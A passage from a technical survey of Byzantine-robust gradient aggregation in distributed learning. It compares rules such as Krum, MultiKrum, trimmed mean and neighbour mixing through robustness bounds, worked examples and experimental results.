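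Bareilles and colleagues show how badly Krum can do by dividing the updates into two groups. For n = 10 and f = 3, four honest workers send 1, while three honest workers and three Byzantine workers send 0. Krum returns 0, the value of the larger group, but the honest average is 4/7. The squared error is 4/3 of the honest updates' variance, so κ is at least 1.33.

A small change makes the example worse. Suppose four honest workers send 1, a fifth sends slightly more than 1, and the other two honest workers and three Byzantine workers send 0. The two groups are equally large, but the group at 0 is tighter, so Krum returns 0. As the fifth worker's value approaches 1, the honest average approaches 5/7 and the ratio approaches 2.5.

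Krum's worst case barely improves when Byzantine workers are rare. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, 50 send 1 and a single Byzantine worker sends 1. The honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. Krum returns 1 because 51 workers send 1 and only 50 send −1. The ratio is therefore 1, while the universal limit for n = 101 and f = 1 is about 0.01. The median also returns 1. Allouah and colleagues use this kind of even split to prove that κ is at least 1/3 for both rules whenever f ≥ 1, however many workers there are.

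### Averaging several good candidates

MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Krum is the special case m = 1. In the even split with 101 workers, MultiKrum with m = 100 discards only one of the updates at −1. It returns 0.02, so the ratio falls from 1 to 0.0004.

A smaller example shows each step. Let n = 7, f = 2 and m = 5. The honest workers send 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have an average of 2 and a variance of 2. Both Byzantine workers send 4.5. Each score is the average squared distance to the five nearest updates, including the update itself:

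| Update | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Krum returns 4, which is 2 away from the honest average. MultiKrum discards 0 and 1 and returns the average of the other five updates, 3.6. The five include both forged updates, so only three are honest, the minimum that the counting argument allows. MultiKrum's output is still closer to the honest average than Krum's, with a ratio of 1.28 instead of 2.

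Keeping more updates also speeds up ordinary training, because each gradient is a noisy estimate and averaging many of them reduces the noise. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) compares how many steps each rule needs when no worker is Byzantine. In their analysis, MultiKrum with m = n − f − 2 trains at (n − f − 2)/n times the speed of the plain average. With n = 100 and f = 10, MultiKrum trains at 88% of that speed, while Krum may drop to 1%.

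Weaker guarantees for MultiKrum existed before Bareilles and colleagues published what they present as the first proof that it is robust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues had proved that MultiKrum's output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. Their proof treats the acceptable directions as a cone and uses the fact that an average of vectors in a cone stays in it. It assumes that all honest workers draw on the same data and that their noise is small compared with the gradient.

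*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* dropped those assumptions for a close variant of MultiKrum. The paper compares the error with the largest distance between any two honest updates, whereas κ uses the variance. The difference matters when there are many workers, because one unusual honest worker can make the largest distance very large while hardly changing the variance.

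The new upper bound for MultiKrum is the smaller of Krum's bound and

(n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)².

The paper's main theorem has its inequality sign reversed, but the proof establishes an upper bound. The second expression falls as m grows because at most f of the kept updates are forged, and a larger m dilutes them. For n = 10 and f = 3, it is below Krum's bound when m is at least 6. The expression is lowest at m = n − f, the largest value the theorem allows.

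### Three groups that fool MultiKrum

Bareilles and colleagues also prove that when n > 3f, MultiKrum with m = n − f has a κ of at least 4f/(n − 2f), which is four times the universal limit. In their example, f workers send −1, n − 2f workers send 0 and f workers send a number just below 1.

Suppose n = 10, f = 3, and the last group sends 0.99. An update at 0 has four updates at distance zero, including itself, and three at a distance of 0.99, so it scores 3 × 0.99²/7, or about 0.42. An update at 0.99 has three updates at distance zero and four at a distance of 0.99, so it scores 0.56. An update at −1 has three at distance zero and four at a distance of 1, so it scores 0.57. MultiKrum keeps the seven updates with the lowest scores, those at 0 and 0.99, and returns their average, about 0.42.

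If the workers at 0.99 are Byzantine, the honest average is −3/7 (about −0.43). The rule has discarded all the honest updates on one side of 0 and replaced them with forged ones on the other. This puts the output about twice as far from the honest average as 0 is, so the squared error is about four times as large as it would be for an output of 0. The variance of the honest updates is 12/49, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 2.97. It approaches 3 as the forged value increases from 0.99 towards 1.

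Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all return 0 for these updates, which gives a ratio of only 0.75. So MultiKrum's advantage over Krum in the other examples doesn't hold for every input.

The next table gives the bounds for n = 10 and f = 3. The upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the median come from Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.75 | no general bound |
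| Krum | 1.33 | 10.2 |
| MultiKrum, keeping seven | 3 | 7.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Median | 0.75 | 12.25 |

The ranges overlap too much to show which rule has the lowest κ. MultiKrum's upper bound is below Krum's, but its lower bound is above Krum's. The lower bounds also depend partly on how thoroughly people have searched for bad examples. The modified two-group example above already raises Krum's lower bound from 1.33 to 2.5.

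Bareilles and colleagues also plot their formulas numerically, without any training or attacks. With n = 100 and f = 10, they vary m from 1 to 90. The formulas give an upper bound that stays at 6.56 up to m = 38 and then falls to 2.62 at m = 90. The lower bounds are 1.20 for Krum and 0.5 for MultiKrum with m = 90, so the ranges for the two rules still overlap. A second plot shows how large m must be before the upper bound starts to fall. As the share of faulty workers shrinks from 10% to 0.1%, this threshold moves towards 17% of the workers.

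The upper bound is loose when few workers are faulty. With f = 0 and m = n, MultiKrum is the plain average and makes no error, but the upper bound is 1, while the lower bound is correctly 0. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which MultiKrum outperforms Krum, and these are better evidence for preferring MultiKrum than the bounds on κ are.

### Mixing neighbours before aggregating

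Allouah and colleagues reduce κ without designing a new rule. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself. The server then passes the n mixed updates to an ordinary rule such as Krum or the median.

The even split shows why this helps. There are 50 updates at −1 and 51 at 1, one of which is forged, and each mixed update is the average of the nearest 100. Mixing moves the updates at 1 to 0.02 and those at −1 to 0. Krum and the median then both return 0.02 instead of 1.

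The method works because the n − f nearest updates to an honest worker differ from the honest updates by at most f swaps. Any forged update among them is no farther away than the honest updates it displaced. Allouah and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the mixed updates of honest workers and the honest average is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. If the rule applied afterwards has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

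8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

When few workers are faulty, mixing brings Krum's guarantee much closer to the universal limit. With n = 100 and f = 1, the guarantee falls from 5.9 to 0.56, while the limit is 0.01. Allouah and colleagues call this optimal because the guarantee with mixing and the limit both shrink in proportion to f/n, but the guarantee is still about 55 times the limit. The trimmed mean already has a guarantee of 0.06 in this case without mixing.

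Mixing lowers the upper bound guaranteed for Krum only if the number of faulty workers, f, is below about a tenth of the total, n. With n = 10 and f = 3, the bound is 38.4 with mixing and 10.2 without. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't show that mixing makes Krum worse.

However, the three-group example shows that mixing cannot reach the universal limit. After mixing, the four updates at 0 and the three at 0.99 all become about 0.42, and the three at −1 become −3/7. Seven of the ten updates are now equal, so any rule with a finite κ must return their common value. The ratio is again 2.97. The same calculation for general n and f gives a ratio of at least 4f/(n − 2f), whichever rule follows the mixing. Without mixing, the trimmed mean would have returned 0, so mixing makes its result worse for this input.

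In practice, mixing helped far more than these bounds suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest workers very different data. For each of five attacks, they recorded the best accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

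| Rule | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Training without Byzantine workers reached 98% accuracy. Mixing did not always help, and under one attack it was followed by a drop in the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. The experiments also included no attack designed specifically against mixing.

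The experiment also included bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues' method of averaging random groups of updates before aggregation. Its worst results were between 36% and 43%. Random groups reduce the spread of honest updates only on average, and an unlucky draw can put each Byzantine worker in a different group. If 17 workers form groups of at most two, four Byzantine workers can corrupt four of the nine averages.

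Nearly a quarter of the workers were Byzantine in this experiment, well above the tenth at which the formula stops showing a benefit for Krum. The trimmed mean's improvement is more striking because its worst accuracy rose from 27% to 79% even though its κ was already within a constant factor of the universal limit. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain, since κ describes only the worst input a rule could receive.

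## Setting the number of faults to withstand

The bounds on κ assume a correct value of f, but in practice the operator has to make a guess, f̂. As before, φ is the number of Byzantine workers actually present. Setting f̂ below φ can ruin the model, and setting it above φ reduces accuracy.

### Guessing too low

Suppose ten workers train a model and three of them are Byzantine, but the server uses the trimmed mean with f̂ = 2. The seven honest workers send 0 and the Byzantine workers send 6,000. Trimming removes two values from each end, leaving five zeros and one 6,000, so the rule returns 1,000 even though the honest workers agree exactly. In general, the output is (φ − f̂)/(n − 2f̂) times the forged value, so the Byzantine workers can make the error as large as they like. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses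 this argument to prove that the trimmed mean has no finite κ once φ exceeds f̂.

They also prove that a whole training run can diverge. In their example, all honest workers have the same loss, w²/2, so differences in their data do not cause the divergence. The Byzantine workers send values that exceed the honest ones by a growing amount, and the parameter w goes to infinity whatever the step size.

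The theorem shows that some rules fail, but others may tolerate the same mistake. The median does not use f̂. Krum can tolerate a guess that is one too low, but not always one that is two too low. Suppose seven honest workers send 0 and three Byzantine workers send 100, 1,000 and 1,000. With f̂ = 1, each score covers nine updates. The squared distances add up to 1,010,000 for an honest update and 880,000 for the forged 100, so Krum returns 100. With f̂ = 2, each score covers eight updates. The sums are then 10,000 for an honest update and 70,000 for the forged 100, so Krum returns 0.

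Even an operator who knows φ can set f̂ too low if only some of the workers take part in each round. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 10 at random each round, it picks one Byzantine worker on average but two or more in about 26% of rounds, and f̂ = 1 would be too low in those rounds. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier convergence guarantee for this kind of training requires the assumed share of Byzantine workers to exceed the true share.

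### Guessing too high

A cautious operator could choose the largest f̂ below n/2. This never weakens the guarantee, because Chen and colleagues prove that a rule with coefficient κ for f̂ Byzantine workers has a coefficient of at most κ for any smaller number φ. Their proof uses the fact that the average of n − φ honest updates equals the mean of the averages of all their subgroups of size n − f̂. The rule's guarantee applies to every subgroup, so it also applies to the full set of honest updates.

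However, a high f̂ still has a cost, which a small change to the earlier 0-and-1 example reveals. Let n − f̂ workers send 0 and f̂ workers send 1. As before, a rule with a finite κ for f̂ faults must return 0. Now suppose that only φ workers are Byzantine and that all of them sent 0. The honest updates are then n − φ − f̂ zeros and f̂ ones, with average f̂/(n − φ) and variance f̂(n − φ − f̂)/(n − φ)². Dividing the squared error by this variance gives

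f̂/(n − φ − f̂).

For n = 10 and f̂ = 3, if every worker is honest, the honest average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.21. The squared error is 0.09, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.43. This ratio rises to 0.5 with one Byzantine worker and 0.75 with three. The table gives the minimum worst-case ratio for ten workers.

| Setting (f̂) | φ = 0 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 | φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
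| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | too low | too low |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | too low |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

With one Byzantine worker, raising f̂ from 1 to 4 makes the minimum more than six times as large.

Chen and colleagues give this derivation, and their theorem states the same bound. (A remark after the theorem misprints the case without Byzantine workers as f̂/(n − 2f̂), but the denominator should be n − f̂.) They also prove that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing, both set to f̂, has a κ of at most 84 times this minimum. They call the bounds optimal because both grow in the same way with f̂ and φ. For n = 10, f̂ = 3 and no Byzantine workers, though, the lower and upper bounds are 0.43 and 36, so they constrain the actual error only loosely.

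### The effect on a training run

Chen and colleagues carry the result over to federated learning in which each worker takes several gradient steps on its own data before sending an update. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest workers' gradients. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the honest average loss, averaged over the run, does not settle below

f̂G²/(n − φ − f̂).

This holds for any constant step size, unless the model never leaves its starting point.

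In the proof, f̂ honest workers have a loss with its minimum at −1, and the other n − f̂ workers, including the φ Byzantine ones, have a loss with its minimum at 0. The Byzantine workers follow the protocol, so all n − f̂ workers send identical updates and the rule must return their common value. With a small step size, the model settles at 0, but the honest workers' average loss has its minimum at −f̂/(n − φ). For n = 10, f̂ = 3 and no Byzantine workers, that minimum is at −0.3.

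The paper also bounds the excess loss, or how far the honest workers' average loss stays above its minimum. It assumes that the excess loss is never more than the squared gradient divided by 2μ, for some constant μ. In the worst case, the excess loss then does not settle below f̂G²/(2μ(n − φ − f̂)). The upper bounds approach 90κG² for the squared gradient and 45κG²/μ for the excess loss. With the best κ that the paper proves, each of these limits is 7,560 times the corresponding lower bound.

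The paper's experiment gives a better idea of the loss in practice. Sixteen workers trained a ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The server used the trimmed mean, and the Byzantine workers, if any, sent random noise. The table shows the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

| Setting (f̂) | No Byzantine workers, very different data | No Byzantine workers, similar data | Four Byzantine workers, very different data | Four Byzantine workers, similar data |
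|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. When four workers were Byzantine and the workers held similar data, estimating one too few Byzantine workers lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, while estimating three too many lowered it by less than two. With very different data, the same errors lowered accuracy by 43 and 11 points. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a high estimate, especially if the workers hold similar data.

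When workers' data differed greatly and f̂ = 4, the model did better with four Byzantine workers than with none (54.6% against 48.5%), although the theoretical minimum error rises with φ. The likely reason is that the attack was crude random noise, which took up many of the extreme positions that the rule trims, so the rule discarded fewer honest values. A more careful attack could reverse this result.

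### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Many training runs have no Byzantine workers. For this case, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error rises with the number of faults it can withstand. The smallest possible worst-case error is f̂/(n − f̂) times the variance, which is the formula above with φ = 0. Chen and colleagues later generalised this analysis.

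The trimmed mean reaches this minimum exactly. Other rules can do much worse when f̂ is small. For 100 workers and f̂ = 10, Yang and colleagues' formulas give 0.11 for the trimmed mean, 0.96 for the median and 1 for the geometric median. All three return the exact average if the honest workers send identical updates. The loss is largest when a minority of workers send one value and the rest send another.

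Yang and colleagues also prove tight lower bounds for whole training runs. According to a summary by the website Deep Paper, their experiments tested MultiKrum and the trimmed mean by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without any attack. When workers had very different data, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from about 89% to about 40% with MultiKrum and to about 10%, no better than random guessing, with the trimmed mean.

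That 79-point loss is far larger than the 22 points Chen and colleagues measured for the trimmed mean with the same two settings. The training procedures differ, and Chen and colleagues reached only 66% accuracy even without trimming, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the set-up. The trimmed mean also lost more accuracy than MultiKrum despite having the lowest possible worst-case error, so the theory does not predict which rule does better.

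Deep Paper reports that nearest-neighbour mixing recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising the trimmed mean from 10% to about 86% when the mixing step was set to withstand one faulty worker. This low setting keeps more information from honest workers but leaves the mixing step vulnerable to two or more Byzantine workers.

### Rules that need no setting

The median and the geometric median require no guess at the number of faulty workers and assume only an honest majority. They also keep no record of past rounds, so a Byzantine worker gains nothing by behaving well at first. Some guarantees explicitly allow the set of faulty workers to change every round. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) prove one in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, for a method that works as long as the number of faulty workers always stays slightly below half of the total.

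These rules still face the trade-off. A rule with a finite κ for every possible minority of Byzantine workers withstands the largest allowed f̂, so it has the same minimum error as a rule with that setting. For ten workers, this minimum is 0.67 times the variance when nobody attacks, and the median reaches it exactly. The same limit applies to a rule that estimates φ from the current updates, because it is still a function of those n vectors. No such rule can withstand every minority and also return the exact average whenever all workers are honest.

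A server can avoid this limit if it knows a bound R on the distance between any two honest updates. The server finds an update that has more than half of all updates within distance R, then averages every update within 2R of it. This keeps all honest updates, so the output is exact if there are no Byzantine workers. Any forged update that remains is at most 4R from the honest average, so φ Byzantine workers can move the output by at most 4Rφ/n. The server does not need to know φ.

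This does not contradict the earlier proof, because the error is now measured relative to the assumed spread R instead of the actual spread. If seven honest workers send 0, three Byzantine workers send 1 and R = 1, the rule returns 0.3 even though the honest workers agree. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines robustness similarly, with an error that shrinks to zero as the share of Byzantine workers does. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), which studies workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour, uses a similar filter with a cutoff based on the noise in honest gradients.

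Such a filter requires a guess about R instead of φ. If R is too small, the filter may discard honest workers with unusual data, and if it is too large, forged updates can do more harm. Byzantine workers cannot defeat a fixed cutoff by behaving well at first. If the server sets the cutoff from past updates, however, they could defeat it by first sending plausible values that widen the apparent spread.

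A method called RSA instead limits how much each worker can influence the model. Every worker keeps its own copy of the model, and a penalty draws these copies towards the server's copy. The penalty is proportional to the distance between a worker's copy and the server's, so a worker's influence on each parameter has the same strength however extreme its values are and however well it behaved in the past. RSA does not need φ, but the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) notes that RSA's error still depends on the number of Byzantine workers.

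### Estimating the number during training

Some methods let the server lower f̂ during training. This is safe if the server has removed a worker that is certainly Byzantine, as in Su and Vaidya's method with stored records. With n = 10 and f̂ = φ = 3, removing one Byzantine worker leaves nine workers, two of them Byzantine, and the minimum error falls from 0.75 to 0.4 times the variance. If the server detects none of the Byzantine workers, f̂ stays at 3, which still matches their number.

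*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) uses statistical evidence instead. The server keeps a running record of each worker's gradients and permanently removes any worker whose record drifts too far from a common reference. The method assumes that honest workers draw on the same data, so that their noise averages out over many rounds. A worker that behaves well at first can stay in the run, but its record starts to drift once it sends forged gradients. The paper proves that workers which stay within the limits do negligible harm. If honest workers hold different data, however, one with rare examples may drift as a Byzantine worker would, and the server may remove it.

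A server that lowers f̂ just because it has seen no attack is much easier to defeat. Suppose three of ten workers are Byzantine but behave honestly for 1,000 rounds, and the server gradually lowers f̂ from 3 to 1. In the next round, the honest workers send 0 and the Byzantine workers send 4,000. The trimmed mean returns 1,000, and this single step can ruin the model before the server can raise f̂ again.

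Estimating φ in every round avoids this delay, but the estimate can still be wrong. ArKrum, a variant of Krum, filters out extreme updates and then estimates how many workers are faulty. In the *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, a self-published benchmark on handwritten digits, ArKrum's lowest accuracy under any attack was 9.6%, compared with 90.9% for Krum. The benchmark has not been peer reviewed, so this is only weak evidence that attackers can exploit the estimator.

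Other methods test updates on data that the server holds, and some of these work even if most workers are Byzantine. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* reports a test of one such method, Bant, in which 60% of the workers trained on false labels. Bant scored 0.956 out of 1, while an older method, Zeno, scored 0.014. These methods need a representative sample of the workers' data, which Chen, Zhang and Huang point out may not be available for privacy reasons. If the server builds up a trust score over many rounds, a Byzantine worker can earn a high score honestly and then use it to give a forged update more weight. Early good behaviour gives no such advantage if the server tests every update afresh.

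## Staying within the range of honest updates in many dimensions

If each update is a single number and n > 2f, the trimmed mean lies between the smallest and largest honest values. For vectors, the equivalent guarantee is that the output lies in the convex hull of the honest updates, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of two updates is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. If all the honest updates share a property that averaging preserves, every point in the hull has it too. For example, if every honest worker sends a list of probabilities that add up to 1, every point in the hull is also such a list.

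*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) determined how many workers this guarantee requires when each update has d coordinates. If workers exchange messages directly and every message arrives on time, n must be at least the larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1. The 3f + 1 requirement comes from the exchange of messages, so a trusted server needs only (d + 1)f + 1 workers. When updates are single numbers (d = 1), the server needs the usual 2f + 1.

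### Three workers at the corners of a triangle

If updates have two coordinates and one worker may be Byzantine, three workers are too few to guarantee an output in the convex hull of the honest updates. Suppose the workers send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any one of them may be Byzantine, so the output must lie in the hull of every pair, which means on all three sides of the triangle. No point lies on all three, so any output misses at least one side, and the guarantee fails if the workers at the two ends of that side are the honest ones.

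In d dimensions, the triangle becomes a shape with d + 1 corners: the origin and the d points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. If the worker with a 1 in coordinate i is Byzantine, every honest update has a 0 in that coordinate, so the output must too. Since this holds for every coordinate, the output must be the origin. But the Byzantine worker may instead be the one at the origin, and the hull of the other updates does not contain the origin. For larger f, placing f workers at each corner shows that (d + 1)f workers are too few.

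With a fourth worker, the server can always stay within the range of the honest updates. If that worker sends (1, 1), the four updates form a square whose diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5). A single Byzantine worker can be on only one diagonal, so the crossing point lies between the two honest updates on the other. If the fourth worker instead sends (0.2, 0.2), the server can return that update, because either the fourth worker is honest or the update lies inside a triangle of three honest ones.

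Tverberg's theorem, a result in geometry, extends this to any number of faults. Any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be split into f + 1 groups whose hulls all share a point. The f Byzantine workers can belong to at most f of these groups, so at least one group is entirely honest, and its hull contains the shared point. The server can therefore use that point without identifying the honest group.

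Vaidya and Garg knew of no fast algorithm for finding Tverberg's shared point in arbitrary dimensions. They offered a linear program instead, but it has separate unknowns for every group of n − f workers, which comes to about 1.6 quadrillion unknowns when n = 100 and f = 10.

Slow messages raise the threshold to (d + 2)f + 1. A server that cannot tell a slow worker from a silent one has to act on n − f updates, and f of those may be forged. It therefore needs n − f ≥ (d + 1)f + 1. Vaidya and Garg prove the same threshold for workers that have no server and can agree only approximately. Mendes and Herlihy independently reached a similar result in 2013.

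### What the threshold demands of a large model

To withstand one Byzantine worker, a model with a billion parameters would need 1,000,000,002 workers. To withstand ten, it would need more than ten billion workers. With 100 workers, a model can withstand one Byzantine worker only if it has at most 98 parameters, and ten only if it has at most eight parameters.

This failure is typical when there are no more workers than parameters and each gradient contains some random noise. The n updates then almost always form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions. No point lies in the convex hull of every n − 1 of them, so the guarantee is unattainable in nearly every round if even one worker may be faulty.

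An output outside the hull may do little harm, however. Suppose 100 workers each send a vector with a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Any two updates are 1.41 apart, but the average of all 100 is only 0.01 from the hull of any 99. The threshold rules out an exact guarantee about where the output lies, but it does not imply that the output must be far from the honest updates.

An outside check on the inputs can remove the dependence on dimension. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) gives a method for asynchronous networks that works with n > 3f when workers can test whether an input is valid, but a training server rarely has such a test.

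### How many honest workers keep a positive weight

The same geometry weakens the guarantee that |H| − f honest workers have positive weight. If each worker's loss is the squared distance from its own preferred point, an output minimises some weighted average of the honest losses only if it lies in the convex hull of the honest workers' preferred points. With (d + 1)f workers or fewer, no method can guarantee that the output lies there, so there may be no valid set of weights.

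Above the threshold, the number of honest workers guaranteed positive weight falls as d rises. Suppose f workers have their minima at each of the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and the remaining workers have theirs at the origin. As in the earlier proof, the output must be the origin. If the Byzantine workers are all among those at the origin, the df workers elsewhere are honest. None of these df workers can have positive weight, because no honest minimum has a negative coordinate to cancel a positive one. At most |H| − df honest workers can therefore be guaranteed positive weight.

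With n = 100 and f = φ = 10, this limit is 80 workers for one parameter, 70 for two and 10 for eight. For nine parameters, there is no guarantee. These are upper limits, and for general convex losses the number that a method can guarantee may be lower.

Further progress has required assumptions about the losses. According to *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019), an extension of the weight guarantee to many variables assumes that every worker's loss combines convex functions from a finite set. Su and Vaidya study this structure in the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, where each loss is a weighted average of the same k functions. *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) drops the count of weights and instead seeks a point that approximately minimises the honest workers' total loss.

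### Staying in range in each coordinate

A weaker guarantee is that each coordinate of the output lies between the smallest and largest honest values for that coordinate. The output then lies in a box around the honest updates. Each coordinate can be handled separately as a single number, so n > 2f is enough with a trusted server, however many parameters the model has.

The box can contain points that no weighted average of honest updates could produce. In an example from Vaidya and Garg, three honest workers send the probability lists

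(2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

If a Byzantine worker sends (0, 0, 0), the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with f = 1 returns (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each coordinate is within the range of the honest values, but the coordinates add up to 1/2, so the result is not a list of probabilities. The coordinate-wise median returns the same vector even if only the three honest workers take part.

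*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all honest updates fit in a ball of radius r, a point in the box can be up to √d · r from the ball's centre, where d is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that is about 31,600 times the radius.

The trimmed mean never makes such a large error relative to the honest spread, because its bound on the robustness coefficient κ holds for each coordinate separately. Summing over the coordinates bounds the squared error by κ times the total honest variance, with no factor of d. The √d therefore reflects how weak the box condition is by itself, and a rule that satisfies the condition may have a much smaller error.

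### Why the hull can be less accurate than the box

Keeping the output in the hull is a stronger guarantee than keeping it in the box, but it can move the output farther from the honest average. Suppose four workers, at most one of them Byzantine, send (0, 0), (0, 0), (30, 1) and (30, −1). If the third worker is Byzantine, the honest hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (30, −1). If the fourth is Byzantine, it is the segment from (0, 0) to (30, 1). These segments meet only at the origin, so a method that guarantees an output in the honest hull must return (0, 0).

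If one of the workers at the origin is Byzantine, the honest average is (20, 0), and the output is off by 20. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean returns (15, 0), which is off by 5. This point is also closer than the origin to the honest average if the third or fourth worker is Byzantine.

*Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) proposes a way to measure this loss. Each group of n − f updates has an average, or centroid, and any of these centroids could be the honest average if exactly f workers are Byzantine. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the centroids. A server that returns the centre of this ball is always at most R from the honest average. A method's approximation ratio is the largest possible distance between its output and the honest average, divided by R.

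In the example, the candidate centroids are (20, 0), (10, 1/3) and (10, −1/3). R is about 5, so the ratio is about 4 for the hull guarantee and about 1 for the trimmed mean.

Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, compare the best possible ratios under different promises about the output:

| Promise | No method can guarantee a ratio below | A known method guarantees a ratio of at most |
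|---|---|---|
| Exact output if all workers are honest and send the same vector | 1 | 1 |
| Exact output if all honest workers send the same vector | 2 | 2 |
| Output in the honest box | √(½ · min(⌊(n − f)/f⌋, d)) | 2√(min(n, d)) |
| Output in the honest hull, if n > (d + 1)f | 2d | 2d + 1 |

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The paper gives the last upper bound as 2d, but its proof yields 2d + 1. For a large model with n = 100 and f = 10, the best possible ratio under the box guarantee is between 2.1 and 20. These limits depend on the number of workers because 100 updates cannot vary independently in a billion directions.

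Minimum-diameter averaging achieves the ratio of 2 by averaging the group of n − f updates with the smallest diameter. That average is one of the candidate centroids, so it is at most 2R, the diameter of the ball, from the honest average. No method that returns the honest workers' common vector whenever they agree can guarantee a smaller ratio. In the earlier example with seven updates of 0, three of 1 and f = 3, such a method must return 0, but the honest average may be 3/7, which is a distance of 2R away.

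A method with a low ratio can still have a large error. Suppose nine honest workers send 0 and one Byzantine worker sends 9,000. With f = 1, the candidate centroids are 0 and 1,000, and the centre of the ball is 500. Returning 500 achieves the best possible ratio of 1, even though the honest workers agree on 0. The Byzantine worker can make this error arbitrarily large because R grows with the forged update. κ does not have this problem because it is defined relative to the honest variance, which forged updates cannot change.

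The ratio also did not predict how well training worked. Cambus and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest workers holding similar data. The method that returns the centre of the ball reached about 77% accuracy after 40,000 rounds. It needed many more rounds than minimum-diameter averaging or a method that stays in the box, both of which have worse ratios.

The same example shows that one output can score very differently on the two measures. Suppose nine honest workers each send a vector with a 1 in a different coordinate, and a Byzantine worker sends the zero vector. With f = 1, any method that guarantees an output inside the box must return zero. Zero is 3.2 times R from the honest average, but its squared error is only 1/8 of the honest variance, and 1/8 is the lowest κ that any rule can have for ten workers and one fault.

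### A ball around the honest updates

Guaranteeing only that the output stays near the smallest ball containing all honest updates avoids both the hull's threshold and the box's √d. Cambus and colleagues argue that keeping the output strictly inside this ball again requires more workers as the dimension grows. But an honest majority is enough in any dimension if the output may lie up to c times the ball's radius from its centre, for some c below √2. Since the honest average lies inside the ball, the output is then at most c + 1 radii from that average.

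*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) proves a theorem that explains why there is no dependence on the dimension. If every β balls in a collection share a point, multiplying all the radii by √(β/(β − 1)) gives the whole collection a common point. Here the collection contains a ball around each group of workers that could be the honest ones. Any β of these groups have at least n − βf workers in common, so any β of the balls share a point whenever n > βf.

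With n > 2f, the factor is √2. With n = 100 and f = 10, any nine groups share at least ten workers, which reduces the factor to 1.06. That is close to the exact ball, whereas the hull guarantee would be impossible for more than eight parameters. Finding the common point still takes a lot of computation, because the server must consider a ball for each of trillions of groups. For workers without a server, Milentijević and Schmid guarantee approximate agreement with n > 3f and outputs within about 2.45 radii of the ball's centre, again in any dimension.

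Existing rules have weaker guarantees. With n = 10 and f = 3, the formulas of Cambus and colleagues give a c of 1.86 for minimum-diameter averaging, 3.5 for the geometric median and 6 for the medoid (the update with the smallest total distance to the others). These are upper bounds, so they do not establish a ranking of the rules.

### How √d room for error led to Bulyan

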